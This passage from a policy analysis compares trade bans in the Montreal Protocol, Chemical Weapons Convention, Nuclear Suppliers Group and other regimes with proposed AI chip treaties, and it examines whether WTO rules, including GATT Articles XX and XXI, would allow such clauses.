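Most governments also wanted an intact ozone layer for their own people. The OECD cites an estimate that skin cancer rates would have quadrupled by 2100 without any controls. In 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that countries' early cuts in CFC emissions were consistent with each country acting in its own interest, so the Protocol may have recorded what governments were already willing to do. Their argument is strongest for the rich countries that cut first. It is less helpful in explaining why South Korea, with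 a growing industry, gave up CFCs a few years later.

Economists have since tried to measure how far countries' decisions to join affected one another. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, modeled ratification as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join. Membership becomes more worthwhile over time, and each accession can either make joining more attractive to others, which speeds up further accessions, or make it less attractive, which leads countries to hang back and free-ride. Wagner used the dates on which countries ratified the Montreal Protocol to estimate the direction and size of this effect, then changed parts of the model to explore its possible causes. Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, applied a similar method to the ratification dates of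 global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020, using a model in which countries can leave as well as join.

These models are the right tool for testing for a tipping point, but ratification dates contain limited information. Two neighbours may join in the same year because one fears losing trade with the other, or because both have just seen the same measurements of the Antarctic ozone hole, and a model has to separate these explanations by assumption. Even if accessions clearly encouraged one another, the trade ban would be only one possible reason, since governments also copy each other and follow large trading partners for other reasons. The OECD study concluded that no one could separate the contributions of the trade bans and the fund, and nothing since has settled the question. The trade clause was probably decisive for some exporting countries, South Korea above all, and insufficient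 for the largest developing ones.

### What membership did and did not change

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and between 1986 and 1994 consumption of CFCs and halons rose by 95% in China and 193% in India, while it fell by 88% in the European Union. World production and consumption still fell by about 60% by 1993, and the OECD found very few cases of producers moving to escape the controls.

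The two sets of deadlines created a black market. Smugglers passed off new CFCs as recycled ones, or as shipments in transit to countries where they were still legal. Estimates in 1997 put the illegal trade at 20,000 tonnes a year. Most of this smuggling went through member countries, so a ban on trade with non-parties could not stop it, and members responded by requiring licences for every import and export. An AI treaty with looser rules for some members would let chip smugglers disguise their shipments in the same way.

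Because the fund paid countries to close down production, some quickly built new capacity to qualify for more compensation. A chip treaty that paid countries to give up their factories would likewise encourage other governments to start building them.

Taiwan could not join the Montreal Protocol as a state, but it traded heavily in goods that used CFCs. In January 1993 Jill Barrett, a British government lawyer, considered a colleague's suggestion that Britain take the position that Article 4 did not apply to Taiwan, which would have left CFC trade with it uncontrolled (*Montreal Protocol*, 1993). The colleague saw little prospect that the members would agree on Taiwan's status, and members who valued China's participation had good reason to avoid the subject. Taiwan eventually regulated the chemicals itself. In 2020 it notified the WTO of an import prohibition under its own regulation for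 chemicals controlled by the Protocol (*Chinese Taipei #5967 (v.1)*, 2020). Leaving Taiwan's status unresolved worked tolerably for CFCs because Taiwan was one market among many. In a chip treaty, TSMC's factories would be the main source of supply, and members could not leave the question open for years.

### Chemicals that can become weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, sorts chemicals into three schedules according to their military and civilian uses, and has a different trade rule for each. Schedule 1 contains substances with almost no civilian use, such as sarin. Members may transfer them only to other members, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

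Schedule 2 includes chemicals with modest industrial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make inks and mustard gas. For the first three years, a non-party could buy these chemicals if its government certified that they would be used only for permitted purposes. Since April 2000, the Convention has barred members from trading them with non-parties. Non-parties can still buy Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, which plastics makers use in very large amounts, with a government certificate. The Convention required members to consider stricter rules after five years, but they have never agreed on a ban.

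Members also decided in 2000 that the Schedule 2 ban would not apply to consumer goods packed for retail sale, or to mixtures containing 1% or less of the most dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals or 10% or less of the others. MIRI's draft has no such exemption for small sales.

Eighty-seven states had ratified the Convention when it took effect, and about 130 had joined by the time the Schedule 2 ban started. By 2025 the total was 193. The trade clause played some part in the most important accession, that of the United States. The American chemical industry's trade association warned that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out, and the Senate approved ratification five days before the Convention took effect. But presidents of both parties had backed the treaty, and the United States had already decided to destroy its own chemical weapons, so the industry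 was arguing for a step the government already partly favored.

Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention for almost thirty years, though Israel signed it without ratifying. Egypt ties its decision to Israel's nuclear weapons, and losing chemical imports is unlikely to change that. Syria stayed out until 2013 and built a chemical weapons stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes despite the trade rules. It joined within weeks of a sarin attack near Damascus, when the United States was threatening air strikes and Russia was pressing it to give the weapons up.

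### Nuclear supply to countries outside the NPT

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its guidelines are political commitments rather than treaty obligations, and each government applies them through its own export licences.

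In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its strictest condition, full-scope safeguards. A country not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty can buy reactors or fuel from members only if it lets the IAEA inspect all its nuclear material, including material it produced itself. Before then, a country could buy a reactor under inspection and run a secret programme elsewhere. India, Pakistan and Israel could not meet the condition without giving up their nuclear arsenals.

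The rule did appear to help elsewhere. Argentina and Brazil accepted full inspections in the early 1990s and later joined the NPT. Both had recently returned to civilian government and were ending their rivalry, which probably mattered more. But Brazil relied on German technology, and Germany had announced in 1990 that it would require full-scope safeguards for new nuclear exports.

The export restrictions left India short of uranium, and by 2008 its reactors were running at around half their capacity. But India had spent three decades designing and building its own reactors, and it had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. The United States wanted India as a partner against China and saw a market for reactors, and it pressed the Nuclear Suppliers Group hard for an exemption. In September 2008 the group's members agreed to exempt India from the full-scope condition. India promised to separate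 its civilian and military plants, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its moratorium on testing. It has since bought uranium from several countries, and it still has not joined the NPT.

China's reactor sales to Pakistan also weakened the rule. When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it had already built one reactor in Pakistan and agreed to build a second. It then supplied four more, two of them of about 1,100 megawatts, and work on a seventh began at the end of 2024. China argued that its earlier agreement with Pakistan covered the later reactors, but the United States and others disputed this. Because the group decides by consensus and has no penalties, it could not stop the sales. The IAEA inspects the Chinese-built reactors but not Pakistan's weapons plants.

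These cases show how a supply cartel among rivals can fail. One large member wanted an exception for its partner, another made its own exception for a partner on the opposite side, and each exception made the other harder to oppose. A chip treaty led by the United States and China would include the same two members. MIRI's two-member council would improve on the suppliers' loose guidelines by requiring both countries to agree to each exception, but only as long as both governments obey the council.

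### Tuna boats and their flags

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets catch limits for its members. During the 1990s, boat owners avoided the limits by registering their vessels in non-member countries. From 1996 ICCAT recommended that members stop importing Atlantic bluefin tuna from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose boats it accused of undermining its rules. It later extended the bans to other species, and in 1999 it imposed a ban on one of its own members, Equatorial Guinea.

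The ban had force because Japan, which bought most of the world's valuable bluefin, took part. Customs officers could apply it because each shipment already needed a document stating where the fish came from and which country's boat had caught it. Panama removed boats from its register and joined ICCAT in 1998, and members then lifted the ban. Honduras joined in 2001 and Belize in 2005. These countries earned only registration fees from most of the boats, so they gave up little by complying.

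The boats themselves were harder to control because many owners switched to another country's flag, and ICCAT then had to name that country too. In 2002 members began keeping one list of individual vessels allowed to fish and another of known offenders. A frontier AI developer could similarly move between jurisdictions, which is an argument for having Belfield's registry of individual chips alongside any rule about countries.

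The bans also did not stop overfishing. The trade clause had brought non-members into ICCAT, but it did not make members keep to the rules. ICCAT's scientists estimated that boats caught about 61,000 tonnes of eastern bluefin in 2007, against a limit of 29,500, and by then members did most of the overfishing.

### The aviation, shipping and money-laundering bodies

Trager and colleagues model their certification scheme on two United Nations agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), and on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). All three set standards that governments apply at home. Individual governments and companies impose the penalties, and none of the three bodies imposes a general ban on a country's exports.

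ICAO audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes serious safety concerns, but it does not normally close airspace to anyone. The United States applies stronger pressure. Its Federal Aviation Administration has rated foreign regulators since 1992. If a country falls below ICAO standards, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight codes. Mexico was under these restrictions from May 2021 to September 2023 and lost traffic to American competitors while it fixed the problems at its regulator. The European Union goes further and bars unsafe airlines, in some cases every airline that a country has licensed.

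These ratings are the closest existing match to certifying a country's AI regulator. The American agency assesses the regulator, a poor rating restricts access to a rich market, and a country can recover its rating by fixing the fault. The agency also rates Taiwan, which is outside ICAO, so the system works without universal membership. But an AI model can serve customers from anywhere, while an aircraft must land where inspectors can reach it. The American penalty also stops growth in only one service and doesn't affect a country's other trade.

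Shipping treaties are enforced mainly in ports, where inspectors can board a foreign ship and detain it until the owner corrects the faults. Groups of port authorities also publish lists of flags with poor records and inspect ships flying those flags more often. Several IMO treaties require members to treat ships from non-parties no more favourably than their own, so a non-party's ship must meet the treaty standard to trade with members. An AI treaty could similarly require foreign AI services, including those from non-parties, to pass the same tests as domestic ones. Such a rule would put less pressure on governments to join than an import ban would, since a firm could comply even if its government stayed out.

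In 2000 the IMO also published a list of countries whose training of ships' officers met its standards. Members could refuse to employ officers from countries not on the list, and port inspectors could inspect those countries' ships more closely.

The FATF evaluates laws against money laundering and publishes two lists of countries that fall short. Countries on the milder list, usually called the grey list, have agreed to fix their weaknesses under supervision. The FATF does not ask anyone to stop dealing with them, but banks ask more questions, take longer, and sometimes close accounts. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its national income, though these countries often had other problems that deterred investors. The FATF calls for countermeasures in the most serious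 cases, Iran and North Korea, under which governments may restrict financial dealings.

The FATF has an impressive record for a body without a treaty. Between 2000 and 2001 it named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, and by 2006 it had removed all of them from the list after they changed their laws. It could rely on a few large banks, which handle almost every international payment and fear American and European regulators, to enforce its decisions at their own expense. AI services don't pass through such a small group of companies, but AI chips do, and a handful of manufacturers and cloud companies could enforce rules in a similar way.

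### Which features carry over to AI chips

Denying chips to non-parties would hurt them more than denying CFCs did. Any country with a competent chemical industry could make CFCs, so South Korea, China and India could consider doing without imports. No country outside the present supply chain can make competitive AI chips quickly. A government that stayed out of a chip treaty would therefore be in a position closer to India's before 2008, when India was short of nuclear fuel and had worked for decades on its own supply.

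Denying chips to non-parties would also cost members more than the Montreal Protocol's trade bans did. CFC makers lost little by cutting off non-parties, since their own governments were closing the industry and they had new chemicals to sell. Chip makers would be giving up customers in a growing market for as long as the treaty lasted, like the nuclear exporters who wanted to sell to India and Pakistan. Countries that complied with the Montreal Protocol also ended up with substitutes that were as good or better. A country that gives up large training runs gets no replacement for them, unless members offer it the use of models they consider safe.

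The Protocol's accounting rule could transfer fairly easily to a treaty that limited each member's stock of computing power. Chips sold to non-parties could count against the exporting country's allowance. Its government would then lose part of that allowance with each sale, and would have a reason to press the buyers' governments to join. This would suit a treaty among rivals better than a ban that each government enforces through its own export licensing, provided that somebody checked the sales figures.

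The comparison with AI is weakest on verification. Scientists can measure CFCs in the atmosphere, and in 2019 they traced an unexpected rise in one of them largely to eastern China, years after China should have stopped producing it. No comparable measurement reveals an illicit training run. The Montreal Protocol's exemption for compliant non-parties relied on national statistics that other countries could roughly check against trade records and atmospheric measurements. A government claiming to comply with an AI treaty without joining would have to admit inspectors to its data centres, and a country willing to do that has little reason to stay out.

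The Montreal Protocol's short list of products is the best model for an import clause. Members could enforce a ban on refrigerators and spray cans because customs officers could recognise them. A list for AI could name online model services, software sold with a model inside, and devices that run a model, but leave out goods that a model helped to design. De Anzizu suggests that the plastics treaty should likewise cover plastics, plastic products and their precursors from non-parties, all of which an importer can recognise.

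The Montreal Protocol also had more time to work than an AI treaty might. It gave countries years of warning before each ban took effect, and the last ones joined 22 years after governments agreed to it. *An International Climate Success Story*, from the Climate Leadership Council, an American group that campaigns for carbon pricing, points out that the protocol started with 46 countries, including the major producers, and concludes that a treaty can begin with a few key partners. That approach was sound for ozone loss, which built up over decades. If one non-party could train a dangerous model within a few months, as MIRI fears, members could not rely on a penalty that takes ten years to bring countries in.

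## Whether WTO rules would allow these clauses

No government ever brought a WTO case against the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, probably because most countries that might have complained had joined or soon would. Members of an AI treaty might face a case, because they would be withholding a more valuable product, possibly for decades, and China has already complained to the WTO about unilateral US chip controls. A non-party keeps its WTO rights against treaty members, so those members would need an exception if the trade clauses broke WTO rules.

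WTO rules are spread over several agreements, including the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, which covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). If two countries cannot settle a dispute by talking, a panel, usually of three trade specialists, decides it. The loser can appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court that now has no judges.

### Withholding chips

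Article XI of the GATT bars members from restricting imports or exports by any means other than duties, taxes and similar charges. It covers export licences, so a licensing rule that normally refuses chips to non-parties would violate it, as would an outright ban.

A GATT panel applied Article XI to chips in 1988. Japan had promised the United States that its chip makers would stop selling cheaply abroad, and the Japanese government monitored export prices and pressed companies to raise them. The European Community complained that the deal was restricting its supply of chips. The panel agreed that Japan had broken the article, although no Japanese law compelled the companies to obey.

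Chip denial would also break the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I, which covers exports as well as imports. The MIRI agreement would make chips easier to buy for parties than for non-parties. Article I requires countries to extend such an advantage to all WTO members "immediately and unconditionally", so they could not make it depend on joining a treaty. A WTO (2022) panel found that American steel and aluminium duties breached this rule because the United States had exempted Australia, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea but not all other WTO members.

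Members could avoid Article XI by taxing chip exports instead of banning them. But a higher tax on sales to non-parties would still break the most-favoured-nation rule, and the United States could not use this approach because its Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

### Cutting off models

Restrictions on model access are much less open to legal challenge. The main duties in the GATS protect foreign services and their suppliers, and the agreement has no equivalent of the GATT's ban on export restrictions. If the United States forbade an American company to serve customers in Kenya over the internet, it would be restricting an American supplier, so Kenya would have little basis for a complaint under the GATS.

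Kenya would have a better case if a Kenyan company ran a data centre in Germany and German law stopped it from serving customers in Kenya. The company would then be a foreign supplier in Germany, and Kenya could claim that Germany treated it worse than suppliers from treaty members. China's complaint about American chip controls also covers related services. According to the US Trade Representative's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, the only GATS article it cites is Article VI, which is about administering rules fairly. This fits the view that GATS gives countries little basis for challenging export restrictions.

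Model weights are harder to classify. A disk with software on it is a good, but WTO members have never agreed whether a download is a good or a service. If downloaded weights are goods, a ban on sending them to non-parties would break Article XI. If they are a service, the ban would probably be lawful. For many years members avoided part of this question by agreeing not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. That agreement has lapsed, and an October 2026 meeting of the General Council ended without a decision on it, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

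### Refusing imports

An import ban on goods from uncertified countries would break Articles I and XI of the GATT, unless a panel treated it as part of a rule on domestic sales. Article III would then apply, and it requires governments to treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones.

The GATS does apply to AI services, because the ban would restrict foreign suppliers. Its most-favoured-nation rule covers nearly all services, so a government that admitted models from certified countries and blocked Country U's would need an exception. The government might also break a commitment to open its market. In 2005 the Appellate Body ruled on a US ban on online betting that Antigua and Barbuda had challenged. The United States had agreed in the 1990s to open a category of recreational services. The Appellate Body read that category to include gambling and treated the ban as a quota of zero,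 which broke the commitment. Many countries made commitments on computer services in the same period, and a panel might find that these cover AI models, even though such models did not exist then.

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) also applies to rules that set product characteristics or "related" production methods. A ban on software that contains an uncertified model would have a fair chance of counting as such a rule. A ban on software that a programmer wrote with the help of an uncertified model might not, since the finished product could be identical to one written without it. The Appellate Body considered a similar question in 2014, when it held that a European ban on seal products did not lay down product characteristics because it depended on who had hunted the seals and why. It left open whether such a ban could be a rule about production methods.

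Trager and colleagues think the TBT agreement would help their scheme because it favours regulations that follow international standards, which the IAIO could set. This would work only if any country could join the IAIO. In 2012 the Appellate Body decided that the group behind a dolphin-safe tuna standard was not an international standardising body, because new countries could join only by invitation. An AI organisation that could turn applicants away would have the same weakness. The standard would also have to concern AI products, whereas a rule that excludes a safe product because its maker's government has no certificate is based on the government's status.

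### The public-safety defence

Trager and colleagues conclude in an appendix that import and export controls on AI are "prima facie" (at first sight) compatible with trade law. They assume that WTO rules apply to AI, which they note is debatable because countries have made no specific commitments about it. They rely mainly on exceptions to the rules. The most important one for civilian AI is the general exception in Article XX of the GATT, which Article XIV of the GATS largely repeats.

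A restriction must pass two tests to be justified under Article XX. First, it must serve one of the listed aims, and for several of them, including protecting human life or health, it must be "necessary". Second, the article's opening paragraph forbids applying the restriction in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that disguises protectionism.

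The appendix describes a four-part necessity test. A panel weighs the importance of the aim, how much the measure contributes to it, and how severely the measure restricts trade, then asks whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect AI controls to pass if they are effective. They are probably right about the importance of the aim, because WTO judges have always ranked human life very high. In a 2001 asbestos case, the Appellate Body also accepted that a government may rely on a minority view held by qualified scientists, so members would need some evidence of the danger but would not have to prove that most experts expect a catastrophe.

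The contribution test is easier to meet for chip denial, because few companies make the chips and large training runs need many of them. An import ban works less directly, by reducing the money that developers in uncertified countries can earn, but that may be enough. In the seal case, the judges accepted that the ban contributed to its aim by lowering demand, although nobody could say how many seals it had saved.

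Alternatives are a bigger problem for an import ban. A non-party could argue that members should instead apply the same tests to every AI service, wherever it comes from. Testing would protect a member's own users about as well as a ban, but it would not address a model that causes harm before it is exported, for instance because criminals steal it or its developer loses control of it. A government defending the ban would therefore have to argue that the ban aims to prevent dangerous development abroad. Whether Article XX lets a country protect life outside its own borders is unsettled, but a danger that could spread everywhere would give every member a direct stake.

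The clause on ordinary 28-nanometre chips in MIRI's draft would be the hardest to defend as necessary, because members could exempt chips that are useless for training.

### Shrimp, seals and discrimination

The appendix takes its necessity test from two disputes, one over South Korea's rules for selling imported beef and the other over American online betting. South Korea lost because it failed the test. The United States passed it but lost on discrimination, because its law seemed to let American companies, but not foreign ones, take online bets on horse races. An AI treaty could also fail on discrimination, which the appendix discusses much less than necessity.

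*US–Shrimp* is the closest precedent for certifying countries. Shrimp nets drown sea turtles unless the nets have a device that lets the turtles escape. From 1989, an American law banned shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting turtles adequately. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that a government may make access to its market depend on the exporting country's policies. The IAIO proposal relies on the same principle, so this ruling supports Trager and colleagues' case more strongly than the beef and betting rulings do.

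The United States still lost because of how it ran the scheme. It expected other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, even if another would have worked as well. It turned away shrimp caught with the right device if they came from a country without a certificate. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt to negotiate with the four countries that complained. It gave some countries three years to adapt and others four months. It gave countries that it refused to certify no hearing, written reasons or appeal.

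The United States then accepted programmes of comparable effectiveness and offered to negotiate with the Asian countries. Malaysia complained again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme. The talks had not produced a treaty, but the judges required only a serious good-faith effort to reach one.

An AI certification body could meet most of these conditions. Trager and colleagues already want it to judge results and leave the methods to each country. It would have to add hearings, reasons and appeals, which would be awkward for standards based on secret information. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state might recommend a computing threshold without explaining it. A country that failed the resulting standard could fairly object that it had not been told why.

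The MIRI agreement would be much harder to justify under WTO rules. It would normally refuse chips to a country that complied without signing, much as the United States refused shrimp caught with the required device, and either the American or the Chinese government could veto a sale without giving reasons. Belfield's scheme is legally safer because its test is whether a country's rules are adequate, provided that the agency will inspect any country that applies.

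*EC–Seal Products* (2014) shows that exceptions can make an otherwise lawful restriction fail. The European Union had banned seal products because its citizens found the killing of seals cruel, but it exempted products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Nearly all products from Greenland qualified, while very few from Canada or Norway did. The Appellate Body agreed that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, another of the aims in Article XX. But it faulted the exemption because seals can suffer just as much in an Inuit hunt, and the EU could not reconcile the exemption with concern for their welfare. The criteria were also vague enough to let in hunts that looked commercial, and the EU had done less to help Canadian Inuit use the exemption than Greenlanders.

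Members of an AI treaty would therefore have to connect each difference in treatment to safety. They could easily explain selling chips to a country that admits inspectors and refusing them to one that doesn't, but it would be harder to explain letting an uninspected ally buy chips for diplomatic reasons. Members also couldn't justify discrimination just by pointing out that the treaty required it. Brazil tried a similar defence in 2007, after it had banned retreaded tyres on health grounds but exempted its partners in the MERCOSUR trade bloc because a regional tribunal had ordered it to. The Appellate Body rejected the defence because the tribunal's order had nothing to do with health.

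An exemption for non-parties that follow the treaty's rules, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, would remove the most obvious discrimination. Drafters who want to use trade restrictions to recruit members have the most reason to leave it out, so their clauses would be the hardest to defend under Article XX.

### What the security exception covers

Many governments would prefer to rely on Article XXI, the GATT's security exception, because it lacks the Article XX bar on arbitrary discrimination. Its second paragraph protects any action that a country "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Trager and colleagues quote those words in their appendix, but the sentence continues with a list. The action must also fall under one of three headings, whose full text Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reprint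 with extracts from the main rulings:

- it relates to fissionable materials, the ingredients of nuclear weapons and reactor fuel
- it relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment"
- it is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations"

The GATS has a nearly identical exception in Article XIV bis, which adds a duty to inform the WTO's services council.

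Article XXI of the 1947 GATT has a separate exception for nuclear materials, so members can deny them without showing an emergency. It has no such exception for AI chips. The military exception would cover a ban on selling chips to a non-party's army or its suppliers. Applying it to hospitals and universities would be a stretch, though members could argue that any chip might end up in military hands. No panel has decided how far the military exception extends. According to *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, countries defending themselves under Article XXI have relied only on the third exception, for an emergency in international relations.

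| Case | Restriction | Claimed emergency | Panel's finding | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Russia–Traffic in Transit*, 2019 | Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia | Conflict between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 | Emergency; the exception applied | Neither side appealed |
| *Saudi Arabia–IPRs*, 2020 | Saudi failure to protect a Qatari broadcaster's rights | Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar | Emergency; the exception covered only part of the conduct | Saudi Arabia appealed; the two ended the case in 2022 |
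| US steel and aluminium, 2022 (four cases) | American duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium | Too much steel on world markets | No emergency | The United States appealed |
| *US–Origin Marking*, 2022 | American rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China" | China's curbs on freedom in Hong Kong | No emergency | The United States appealed |

Russia argued in the first case that each country decides for itself whether Article XXI applies, and the United States largely agreed. The panel concluded instead that the words "which it considers" do not apply to the three headings, so a panel can check whether an emergency exists and whether the country acted during it. Weiler and colleagues' extracts show that the panel relied partly on the records of the 1947 negotiations, in which an American delegate warned that an exception for any security measure "would permit anything under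 the sun".

The panel described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a country. Ordinary political and economic quarrels do not qualify. In an emergency, a government can define its own security interests, as long as it does so in good faith and explains them more fully the further the situation is from war. The restriction must be a plausible way to protect those interests, but the government judges for itself whether it is necessary. Russia met these conditions and won the case.

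The plausibility test is lenient, but a government can fail it. Saudi Arabia had cut off nearly all dealings with Qatar, and the panel accepted that this justified preventing a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it found no connection between the crisis and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate channel that was copying the broadcaster's programmes.

The 2022 panels set a higher standard for an emergency. The United States argued that the global steel surplus was an emergency, as Johnson recounts in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, but the panel required something comparable to war in its effect on relations between countries. In the Hong Kong case, the panel looked for "a breakdown or near-breakdown" in those relations. It compared its test to a thermometer running from friendly relations to a complete break, and placed most political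 tensions too far from the break to count. It decided that the situation in Hong Kong lacked the "requisite gravity", a phrase quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Again Rejects WTO Ruling on National Security Grounds*.

### A permanent clause against a friendly country

Suppose Norway has good relations with every member of an AI treaty but declines to join because it finds the limits too strict. Germany, a member, blocks chip exports to Norway under the treaty. Norway files a complaint at the WTO, and Germany invokes Article XXI.

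Germany would very probably lose under the 2022 rulings, because German and Norwegian ministers would still be meeting and the two countries would still be trading gas and cars. The danger of the technology would not help Germany much, because the panel in the Hong Kong case said it would look at how far relations had deteriorated, whatever the cause. A hazard that threatens everyone may not damage relations at all.

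Germany's best reply would be to point to an emergency elsewhere. The panel noted that an emergency need not involve the country that invokes the exception. It gave the example of the United States before it entered the Second World War, when it controlled its trade tightly because of the fighting in Europe. If treaty members were close to conflict with a third country that was racing to build superintelligence, Germany could plausibly say that chips sold to Norway might be resold to that country. Germany could then decide for itself whether the ban was necessary.

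This argument works only during a crisis, because the exception covers action taken "in time of" an emergency. A treaty clause is meant to apply all the time. *If I Were an Appellate Body* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2023) notes that the Hong Kong panel did not say how long a breakdown in relations can last, which leaves doubt about whether the exception could excuse a permanent refusal to apply WTO rules. Members could draft the clause to take effect when they declared an emergency and lapse afterwards, but they would then have to make a new decision each time, which Trager and colleagues' strong version is meant to avoid.

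The MIRI agreement depends on close cooperation between the United States and China, so its two leading members could hardly claim that their own relations had broken down. They would have to point to trouble with another country.

Norway might also question Germany's good faith, since the ban would end on the day Norway signed. The 2019 panel warned governments against relabelling trade interests as security interests. Germany could reasonably answer that signing would bring in inspectors and inspection would remove the danger. That answer would be weaker if Norway had offered to admit the inspectors without signing.

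The Article XXI defence is strongest when chip denial protects members directly from a feared rival, and weakest when members use the denial to recruit a country they trust. If a non-party were close to building a system that members thought could destroy them, and members were threatening force as MIRI's Article XII allows, few panels would deny that there was an emergency.

The United States rejects this line of cases. After the steel rulings, its trade office repeated that WTO panels cannot review questions of national security (USTR 2022). According to IELP Blog's *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2*, the United States also planned to lead work on an official interpretation of Article XXI. Adopting one requires the votes of three-quarters of WTO members, and they have not done so. If the American view prevailed, every trade clause in an AI treaty would be lawful once a member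 called it a security measure, and so would any export restriction a non-party imposed in return.

### Asking for permission first

Treaty members could avoid most of these arguments by getting a waiver from the WTO, a temporary release from particular rules. The Kimberley Process is a good model. Governments started it in 2003, after rebel armies in Angola and Sierra Leone had paid for their wars in the 1990s by selling diamonds. Participants certify that their rough diamonds do not come from such groups and refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. These import and export bans against non-parties conflict with Articles I and XI, just as a chip treaty's would. In May 2003 the WTO's General Council waived both articles, and a related one, for Canada, Japan, Sierra Leone and other members that had asked. The WTO has renewed the waiver several times.

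WTO members can grant a waiver in exceptional circumstances by a three-quarters majority, which would take more than 120 governments. The waiver must have an end date, and members review it every year. In practice they look for consensus, so one determined opponent can usually stop a request. The diamond waiver met almost no opposition because nearly every country that produced or traded rough diamonds was in the scheme, the trade was small, and nobody wanted to defend the rebels. If China stayed outside a chip treaty, the treaty's members would be asking it not to object to its own exclusion. A waiver would be much more realistic with both the United States and China inside. The members would have little reason to object to renewing it every few years, since their case for it would depend on the danger lasting.

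The UN Security Council offers a route outside the WTO. Article XXI(c) of the GATT protects action that a country takes under its UN Charter obligations to maintain peace and security, and the Charter overrides other treaties. Unlike Article XXI(b), this clause does not include the phrase "which it considers", so a government needs an actual obligation, and the Council would have to order the restriction. A resolution that merely praised an AI treaty would probably not be enough.

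The UN Security Council has already required all countries to stop selling long lists of goods to North Korea. In Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, it required every country to control exports that could help terrorists and other private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require all countries to withhold large numbers of AI chips from anyone not subject to inspections. It would bind non-parties to the treaty too, because they accepted the Council's authority when they joined the UN.

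Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto such a resolution, so it could not be used against China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, or against countries they protect. It would suit a treaty like MIRI's, provided that Russia, France and the United Kingdom did not object.

WTO rules would not stop a treaty from restricting trade with countries outside the WTO, such as Iran and North Korea, because those countries have no WTO rights to enforce. The rules also would not stop WTO members that had all signed the treaty from restricting trade among themselves, since each would have agreed to it.

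### China's complaint and the missing court

China's WTO complaint about the American chip controls (DS615) could have produced a ruling on chip denial. China asked for talks on 12 December 2022, two months after the United States introduced broad controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to USTR, China claimed breaches of GATT Articles I, X and XI and of the agreements on services, intellectual property and trade-related investment. Russia and Taiwan asked to join the talks. The United States turned Russia down because of its invasion of Ukraine, the Taipei Times (2023) reported.

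The case has gone no further. A country can ask for a panel 60 days after it requests talks, so China could have had one in 2023. In January 2026 USTR still listed the dispute as pending, with no entry after February 2023. China has continued to object outside the WTO. In June 2026 a commerce ministry spokesperson accused the United States of abusing export controls and harming supply chains (Xinhua, 2026, *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains*).

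China's newer technology cases instead challenge Indian measures. One concerns incentives for batteries and electric vehicles, and the other concerns tariffs on IT goods and incentives for solar panels. EIN Presswire's *Members consider Chinese request for dispute panel on solar, IT goods measures* describes the second case, in which China wants India to open its market.

An earlier dispute came closer to chip denial. In 2019 Japan tightened export licences for three materials that South Korean companies use to make chips and displays: fluorinated polyimide, resist polymers and hydrogen fluoride. South Korea asked for a panel, according to antidumping.vn's *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries*. It withdrew the complaint in 2023, as the two governments repaired relations. No panel has ruled on whether a country may withhold chip technology on security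 grounds.

China may have decided that a ruling would be of little use. The United States has blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body for years, and since December 2019 it has had too few judges to hear a case. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* lists the American objections, including that the body misses deadlines and treats its earlier rulings as binding precedent. In September 2026 the United States blocked the start of a selection process for the hundredth time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

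The WTO's Appellate Body has no judges, so a losing government can keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. WTO members normally adopt a panel's report automatically, but an appeal suspends adoption until the Appellate Body decides. According to the WTO's annual report, appeals were pending in 25 disputes at the end of 2022. The United States has since appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings. EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026) reports that the country also appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits early in 2026. If a non-party won a case over a chip clause, the United States could appeal and keep enforcing the clause.

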